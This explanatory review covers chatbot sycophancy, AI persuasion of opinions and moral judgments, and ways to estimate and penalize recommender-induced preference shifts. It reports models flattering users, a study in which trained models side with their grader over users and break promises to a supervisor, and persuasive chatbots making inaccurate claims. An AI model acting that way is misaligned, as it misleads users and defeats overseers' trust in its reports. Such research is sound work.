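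### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training for the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

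The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it rewarded the same agreeableness as the training did. Results from the automated tests also looked good, but none of the automated tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data.

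The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to try some releases with volunteers first. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a later system card (a developer's published safety report on a model) that documents a training reward aimed directly at sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

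In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, much as a longer horizon led the simulated recommender to stop showing clickbait. But it would also reward any lasting change that makes people easier to satisfy, which is how Alice's assistant went wrong.

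Sycophancy rose sharply in a major product alongside an approval-based reward, but the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and has published no comparison that isolates the ratings' effect.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Chatbots can be sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models scored at least 92% as high after only imitating example answers as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it level or lowered it in the other five.

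This is a strong argument against blaming approval for all sycophancy, but a weaker defense of thumbs ratings, because the preference training used prepared sets of better and worse answers rather than repeated rounds of live ratings from the people being flattered. Some of the example answers may also have come from older chatbots trained on human approval, in which case imitating them would pass on a habit that approval had helped create.

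People's preference for agreement also depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. Paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among Chatbot Arena's visitors and 1.5 points in a collection that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values. Much of this preference was reasonable, since it was often strongest when the user was right.

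The collections differed most when users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country group slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena voters are the closer match to users tapping thumbs-up, because they just pick the answer they like.

Sycophancy can also increase after training ends. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

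### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a chatbot to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general lesson than flattery. In ordinary use, this would be hard to distinguish from trying to help, since a good grader rewards helpful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false information about who wants what.

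They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader favors a certain coding style, $f$, and users favor the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy then uses style $f$, the measure is based on this difference:

$$R(\text{grader favors } f,\ \text{users oppose it}) - R(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{users favor it})$$

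The result is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The researchers applied the test to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, taken from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less when users and leadership conflicted and no grader was involved, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them.

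The same method affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

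This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, at least in coding tasks. The study didn't test thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but when users' ratings supply the reward, the users are in effect the grader. A model with this tendency would favor answers that users approve of, even when those answers conflict with what they need.

### Sycophancy in current models

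Leading chatbots still often give in when users press them. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user sent five messages to each of eight models, pressing for a particular answer. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% of those the judge cited came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them.

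These rates don't describe everyday use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This makes the test harder in general and probably hardest for that model. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Rankings also vary with how sycophancy is defined, and two earlier benchmarks put Google's Gemini models at opposite ends.

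Developers can reduce sycophancy considerably, but the chatbot may become colder. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failure rate in the FIGS test from 64.4% to 7.4%. In separate scenarios about emotional support, Gemini ignored, distorted or overrode what users had shared in 41.8% of conversations with the instruction, up from 5.5% without it. An instruction that asked for both accuracy and warmth lowered the failure rate to 24.9% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that instruction to their own test. Anthropic reports a milder trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to discourage or moralize.

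## How conversation with AI changes considered judgments

Ratings given on the spot can reward flattery, so a developer might ask users to judge a chatbot's advice later, once they have thought it over. These later ratings are more reliable only to the extent that the chatbot hasn't already influenced the users' thinking. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to leave his brother off a guest list, and it assures him that he was. If he still believes this a week later, he will probably rate the advice highly, because he is judging it by a view that the advice helped to form.

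### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, as the person voters there had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

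Afterward, participants rated on 7-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows the average difference between those who got the sycophantic reply and those who got the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
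| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions, although nobody tracked whether they did. Optimizing for either measure would therefore also tend to make users surer they were right. Users might not notice, because people described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one.

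The design makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user described. The gap of about one point could mean that approval made people surer, disapproval made them less sure, or both. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

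### Comparing flattery with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

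These outcomes differ from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but they suggest that disapproval produced part of the earlier gap. Sycophancy may often leave people with a view that a frank friend would have changed. Whether that counts as an induced shift depends on the baseline. The chatbot has changed what the man ends up believing if he would otherwise have asked his sister, who would have told him to call his brother, but it may have changed very little if he would have asked nobody.

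In the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, which the researchers chose because agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on people's certainty or their intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong.

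The sycophantic chatbot made participants less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral chatbot, although they spent as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues think that this closeness made human company seem less satisfying by comparison, much as better chatbots may have made voters on Chatbot Arena pickier. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but can't establish it. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory.

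The trial suggests that a chatbot can change a considered judgment without arguing for anything, since nobody told these participants that their friends were poor listeners.

### Everyday opinions and emails

People badly want support in personal conflicts. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on more ordinary tasks. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day workweek, with the chatbot. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using the chatbot's feedback.

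The baseline and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly in how respectful, trustworthy or satisfying people found them. People changed their stated opinion in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference among the four versions. The versions also did not differ in how long people talked to them or in the quality of the finished emails, which improved by about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale.

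These results are weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. Each version had only about 50 users per study, too few to detect modest effects. The baseline chatbot was already quite sycophantic. On standard tests with two possible answers, it gave the one that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, so the study mostly compared a sycophantic chatbot with more sycophantic ones. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

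People were less confident after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, though correcting for the number of tests made this result less certain. They also rated it lower on respect and satisfaction than any other version. If doubt is sometimes the right response to a good objection, a developer who trains on satisfaction will tend to select against a chatbot that produces warranted doubt.

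Writing assistants could also change opinions if a user accepts a suggested sentence because it reads well and later comes to hold the view it expresses. Naveed and Fain cite studies in which AI assistance changed what users believed as well as what they wrote. Their own writing tasks could not test this, because the emails were complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors, and the researchers measured only the writing.

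### Training a chatbot to change opinions

In these studies, the researchers set the chatbot's manner with instructions, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also used people's opinions as a training signal. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for a set position, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues and more than 91,000 conversations. The persuasive effect is the difference between these people's average opinion afterward and that of a control group.

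The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points on average. The effect of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

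Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to the person added only about 0.4 points. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

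But the more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in open models by 2.2 percentage points. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

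In these experiments, conversation was also 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that in the United States neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Both papers found that tailoring adds little.

### Voters and expert persuaders

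Many people hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their views on policy. In an experiment described in Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

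*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models by about 13. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

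The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

### Moral judgments

Learning a fact can change someone's policy opinion, but moral judgments often rest on intuition. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research in which reasoned arguments without emotional resonance often failed to change moral positions. A chatbot might therefore be expected to influence moral judgments less than policy opinions.

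*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found large shifts in moral judgments. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, while the control chatbot did not change them. Participants found the two equally likable and convincing and did not realize that one had been instructed to persuade them.

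The immediate shifts ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations and were larger two weeks later. Effects this large in a sample this small need replication, especially since persuasive effects usually fade. The title's phrase "moral values" is also broader than the evidence, which concerns ratings of particular scenarios. If the conversations had altered a general principle, participants' views on punishment might have changed too, but they did not.

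### Reasons and other means

A conversation can change someone's judgment by giving them reasons that bear on the question, such as evidence that a policy would lower rents. It can also do so through flattery, a confident tone or a stream of claims too fast to question. A rough test is whether the person would return to the old view after learning that the claims were false or left out important evidence. Someone persuaded by the reasons should at least reconsider.

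Much of what the chatbots did in the persuasion experiments looks like giving reasons. They made factual claims, and automated fact-checking rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concludes from the voter study and the 2025 experiments that the chatbots persuade more by accumulating factual claims than by psychological manipulation.

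That conclusion is too optimistic, because factual claims can be false. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people hardly noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A person may reason well from a false statistic and still form a poorly supported opinion.

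It is also unclear how making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the listener, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If people rely on the list's length, they may not have weighed any of its claims. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. Slowing the models down doesn't distinguish them either, because it both reduced the number of claims and gave listeners more time to think.

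A chatbot can mislead people with true claims if it selects them to support one side. A chatbot told to argue for rent control will present different facts from one told to argue against it, and someone who talks to only one of them hears only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI dialogues durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories and another in which they persuaded people to adopt such beliefs. If the same kind of conversation can move people toward the truth or away from it, a change of mind is weak evidence that the new view is better. This is less worrying for policies with good arguments on both sides.

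Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from AI rather than a human, yet it changed their judgments just as much. This suggests that their trust in the source didn't affect how much weight they gave the advice. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. Tribal loyalty may explain this, but it is also sensible to discount a source that may be choosing which facts to present.

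A relevant fact, a false statistic, a compliment and an impression of expertise can all influence a participant in a single conversation, while researchers record only that the participant's opinion moved by 10 points. To separate these influences, researchers could vary the accuracy of the claims while keeping their number and speed the same. They could then tell participants which claims were false, show them the best opposing case and ask for their opinion again.

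### How long the changes last

Participants might also give the answer they think the researchers want. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* points out that short-lived shifts are hard to distinguish from this kind of outward compliance, so follow-up surveys are important. The main results for political opinion are:

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
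|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policies (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Voter study | 1 month | About a third |
| AI models on UK policies (2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on UK policies (2026) | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The figure for voters comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) in a follow-up that the researchers had not planned in advance. Nearly 2,800 people answered it.

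The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it shrank to 40% of its size each month, only about 1% would remain after five months, or 0.13 points out of 12.9. The experiments used different models and issues, but comparing them suggests that most of the shift disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

Effects on behavior may fade completely. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

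A developer who waits before asking for a judgment therefore removes much of the influence of one conversation, though probably not all of it. But the evidence comes from political arguments, mostly with paid participants. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up with their participants, so nobody knows whether those who felt vindicated still did a month later, or whether they ever apologized.

The largest gap in the evidence on persuasion is the effect of repeated conversations, which matters because many people use the same chatbot every day. Ten conversations could move someone's opinion by 19 points if each left behind another 1.9 points, but if each only renewed a fading effect, the total might never rise much above the 13 points that one conversation produces. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments to find out which happens.

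## Estimating induced shifts and penalizing them

A company that wants to avoid changing its users must first find out whether it is doing so. Suppose a listener skipped jazz in January and plays it every evening in June. She may have come to enjoy music she used to dislike, or she may have discovered that she liked jazz all along. In the second case, the service changed what she chooses but not what she can enjoy. If the company looks at her ratings instead of her plays, she may just be giving higher numbers without enjoying the music more.

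Economists face a similar problem when they study repeat purchases, because the first purchase may cause the second, or a stable taste may cause both. Zielnicki and colleagues trace this problem to James Heckman's work in 1981 and 1991. The problem is no easier when an algorithm chooses what people see.

### Patients who move the yardstick

Medical researchers have studied changes in how people use a scale for decades, because many trials rely on patients' own ratings of their health. Some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift as an effect that occurs when a change in people's answers is not fully explained by a change in what researchers meant to measure. They discuss three causes:

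- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterward rates the same back pain 3.
- Reprioritization is a change in what matters most. After a car crash that leaves lasting disability, good relationships may count for more in someone's quality of life than physical fitness does.
- Reconceptualization is a change in what the question means to the person. After a depression, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

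Recalibration doesn't change the back pain itself. The other two kinds of response shift can be changes in considered judgment, since the person now evaluates their life differently. Researchers who corrected for all of them would therefore discard some real changes along with the false ones.

The then-test, a common way to detect recalibration, asks people right after the final survey to rate again how they were at the start. Researchers proposed it in 1979, after participants in a program meant to reduce dogmatism had rated themselves as more dogmatic at the end, although interviews suggested that the program had helped. Perhaps it had given them a stricter idea of what dogmatism is. If our listener rated jazz 5 in January and 8 in June, but in June says that her January enjoyment deserved a 7, the then-test attributes two of the three extra points to a change in how she uses the scale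 and one to enjoyment.

The method depends on memory, and people often reconstruct the past from how they feel now and how much they think they have changed. A listener who believes that the service broadened her taste may recall enjoying jazz less than she actually did. In *Item response theory and factor analysis as a mean to characterize occurrence*, a study of 381 breast cancer patients, the then-test indicated recalibration on 11 of 22 aspects of quality of life six months after surgery. Faulty recall could have produced some of that apparent recalibration.

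Interviews don't fully solve the problem. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 interview-based studies. In 10 of them, the researchers noted other possible explanations, such as poor recall or difficulty putting feelings into words. In one study, men treated for prostate cancer readily described sexual and urinary problems when asked, but left them out when rating their general health because they didn't consider them health problems. Without an interview from before the illness, it is hard to know whether the men had redefined health or had always thought of it that way.

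*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) found that 130 of 150 studies detected at least one response shift, though only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. Median effects for recalibration, a change in how people use a scale, were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. The shift in political opinion on X was 0.12, so recalibration can be larger than the shift researchers are trying to measure. However, recalibration may be smaller with a new feed, which is less of an upheaval than illness, and in a randomized experiment it distorts the result only if it differs between the groups.

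### Discovering an old taste

Learning about a fixed taste can look even more like a changed taste. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose true tastes $\beta$ never change but who has to estimate them from experience. Her enjoyment of a bundle of goods $x_t$ is:

$$u_t = \alpha + x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a known starting level, $x_t'\beta$ adds up the value of everything in the bundle, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. She compares her enjoyment with what she expected and uses the surprise to update her estimates $\hat\beta$:

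$$\hat\beta_t = \hat\beta_{t-1} + \omega_t\,(u_t - \text{expected } u_t)$$

The weights $\omega_t$ depend on which goods she has experienced together. One of the paper's examples has four goods, say jazz, soul, funk and disco. The listener has heard each one alone once, and also jazz with soul, soul with funk, and funk with disco. Now she hears jazz alone again and enjoys it one point more than she expected. By the formula, her estimate rises by 0.38 for jazz, falls by 0.15 for soul, rises by 0.06 for funk and falls by 0.03 for disco.

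She lowers her estimate of soul because, if jazz is better than she thought, it deserves more of the credit for the evening when she heard the two together. Her tastes haven't changed, but an engineer would see her lose interest in soul without having heard any more of it, which could look like an induced shift in taste.

A service can also control how fast she learns. If she overrates soul by one point and underrates jazz by one point, she will on average enjoy an equal mix of the two as much as she expects, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. Combinations of genres that she has already heard together tend to slow her learning, and she learns fastest when she hears each genre alone and equally often. Stable choices are therefore weak evidence that a service has respected someone's tastes, because it may have kept her from discovering them.

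Theory does offer one way to distinguish learning from real change. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, notes that if someone is only learning about a fixed taste, her best estimate today must equal the average of what she expects to estimate later:

$$E[u_v(z) \mid \mathcal{F}_s] = u_s(z) \quad \text{for } v \ge s$$

In this formula, $u_s(z)$ is the value she puts on item $z$ at time $s$, and $\mathcal{F}_s$ is everything she knows at that time. If she could foresee rating jazz a 7 next month, she would already rate it a 7. A steady drift she could have predicted is therefore a sign that her taste itself is changing.

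The test is hard to apply to a recommender. It assumes that people learn without bias, but if most listeners start out underrating jazz, their ratings will rise as they learn. The service might also correctly predict, from data on millions of similar users, that a listener will discover that she likes jazz, even if she could not have predicted it herself.

### What a randomized holdout can settle

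A holdout is a group of users, chosen at random, whom a company keeps on an older or simpler version of its system. If the holdout group and the other users rate the same songs after a year, the average difference between their ratings is the effect of the newer version. Aging and fashion affect both groups alike, so they can't explain the difference. This is the best available evidence of whether a system changes people, but it shows only the average effect relative to the version the holdout group used.

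Comparing two groups of users while they use different systems doesn't show how the systems have changed them, because the groups are reacting to different things. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes a solution. One group of browsers uses a new ad system throughout the experiment. Each day, researchers also give the new system to a different random set of browsers that have almost always had the old one. Both groups have the same system that day, so any difference in clicks comes from what they saw earlier. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper by Google researchers, applied similar experiments to search ads and found that people became more or less inclined to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before.

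That shows the users changed, but they probably learned something rather than developed different tastes, because people who have seen bad ads have good reason to expect more bad ads.

Studies of personalized feeds need a stricter comparison, because the same algorithm shows different items to people with different histories. A difference between groups that lasts for weeks can therefore come from what the system has learned about people, even if the people themselves haven't changed. Luo and colleagues, for example, attribute the lasting effect of the sleep-reminder campaign to a change in the feed. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to have both groups judge the same items.

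Users who leave can also distort the comparison. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, warn that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term yet lower total value because users leave. A survey of the remaining users would miss the same loss, so researchers should also question those who left. Long-standing users in a holdout may already carry the effects that the holdout is supposed to reveal, as the difference between switching X's algorithm on and off suggests.

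Suppose a company avoids all these problems and finds that its users like jazz more than the holdout group does. It still doesn't know whether the users acquired a new taste or discovered one they already had. It could play both groups the same ten jazz tracks and see whether the holdout group catches up. If it catches up quickly, that would suggest discovery, though ten tracks might also begin to change a taste.

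### Predicting a shift before release

A holdout reveals a shift only after the system has caused it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using existing records to predict shifts before a new recommender is released. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The records contain slates and picks but not preferences, so the method has to infer the preferences.

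The first step is to assume a choice model, a rule that links preferences to picks. As in the models of exposure, an item's value to the user is $x^\top u_t$, which combines the item's features $x$ with the user's preferences $u_t$. The assumed rule is:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \;\propto\; P(s_t = x)\; e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}$$

The first factor is that type of item's share of the slate. $\beta$, which is unrelated to the tastes in the previous model, measures how consistently people pick what they value. If a slate is half jazz and half pop, and jazz is worth one point more to the user, she picks jazz 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta = 4$.

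This example also shows why the assumption is necessary. If she goes from picking jazz 73% of the time to 98%, she may have become more consistent, or her preference for jazz may have become four times as strong, and her picks would be the same either way. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences and how they change seems too difficult without some such assumption. They add that even with an assumption, different beliefs about a person's preferences may fit her choices equally well.

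The second step is to learn how preferences evolve. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs the probability of each set of preferences she might have next. The choice model converts these into a prediction of her next pick:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, \text{history}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history})$$

Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones. The training data doesn't include the preferences, and nobody writes down a rule such as mere exposure.

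The third step is to simulate users under a new policy. The policy chooses a slate, the network predicts the user's preferences and the probability of each pick, and the program draws a pick at random from those probabilities and adds it to the history. Repeating this many times produces a forecast of how preferences would change. Since earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' preferences, the researchers also train one network to infer initial preferences from later picks, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start.

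### A test world on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check it. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so a perfect match has a value of 1 and an opposite item has a value of −1. The users start with preferences near 130°.

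How consistently users choose varies around the circle, with one peak at 80° ($\beta = 1$) and a higher one at 270° ($\beta = 4$). Users near 270° choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users gradually adopt preferences that would make them enjoy the feed they expect, and they expect future feeds to exaggerate whatever is common in the current one. They have to pick something at every step and cannot leave.

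A long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, drove most users toward 270°, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Under a recommender that showed content at random, users drifted mostly the other way, toward 80°. The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would increase the recommender's reward, so these results don't show how often it does so in practice.

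The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as exact calculations that used the simulation's true rules. The estimates stayed close when the researchers gave the method a moderately wrong choice model, with incorrect values of $\beta$ around the circle, and got worse as the error grew. Wrong choice models also predicted users' picks less well, and engineers could check those predictions against real data.

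That check is useful, but it can't detect an error that leaves the predicted picks unchanged, such as mistaking consistency for strength of preference. This ambiguity didn't arise in the test world because every preference there had the same strength, but real preferences differ in strength.

### Two safe shifts and a penalty

Forecasting a shift doesn't settle whether it is a problem. Carroll and colleagues name a few safe shifts, which designers agree in advance to treat as unproblematic, and measure how far a policy takes people from them, rather than trying to define bad shifts. In one safe shift, which they call very crude, the user keeps her initial preferences $u_0$. In another, her preferences change as they would under a random recommender, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and consider all content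 without a recommender, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

The measure of distance compares how much the items a user picks are worth under two sets of preferences, those she has under policy $\pi$ and the safe ones:

$$D = \sum_t E\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Suppose the recommender has moved someone from 130° to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 by her present preferences and −0.77 by her initial ones, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If a random recommender would have taken her to 80°, the item is worth −0.98 by the preferences she would have had there, and the step adds 1.98.

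This measure can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is negative when the items the user picks have more value under the safe preferences than under her present ones. It also depends only on those items, so if she loses her taste for opera while the recommender shows her only football, the measure won't reflect the loss.

The penalized objective is engagement minus a weighted amount of each distance. Since engagement appears inside both distances, the formula simplifies, as long as the two weights add up to less than 1. Up to a constant factor, the system maximizes:

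$$\sum_t E\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1 (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_0 + \nu_2 (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{random}}\big]$$

The method evaluates every item by three sets of preferences: the person's current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed with a random feed. The experiments weight all three equally, which corresponds to a penalty of one third on each distance.

For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until a recommender shows him some. If it left him alone, his preferences would not change, so both safe versions of him are the old Bob. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, the present Bob gives another conspiracy theory a score of 100, but each safe version gives it −100, for a total of −100. Leaving the old Bob alone gets 10 from all three, for a total of 30, so the recommender does that.

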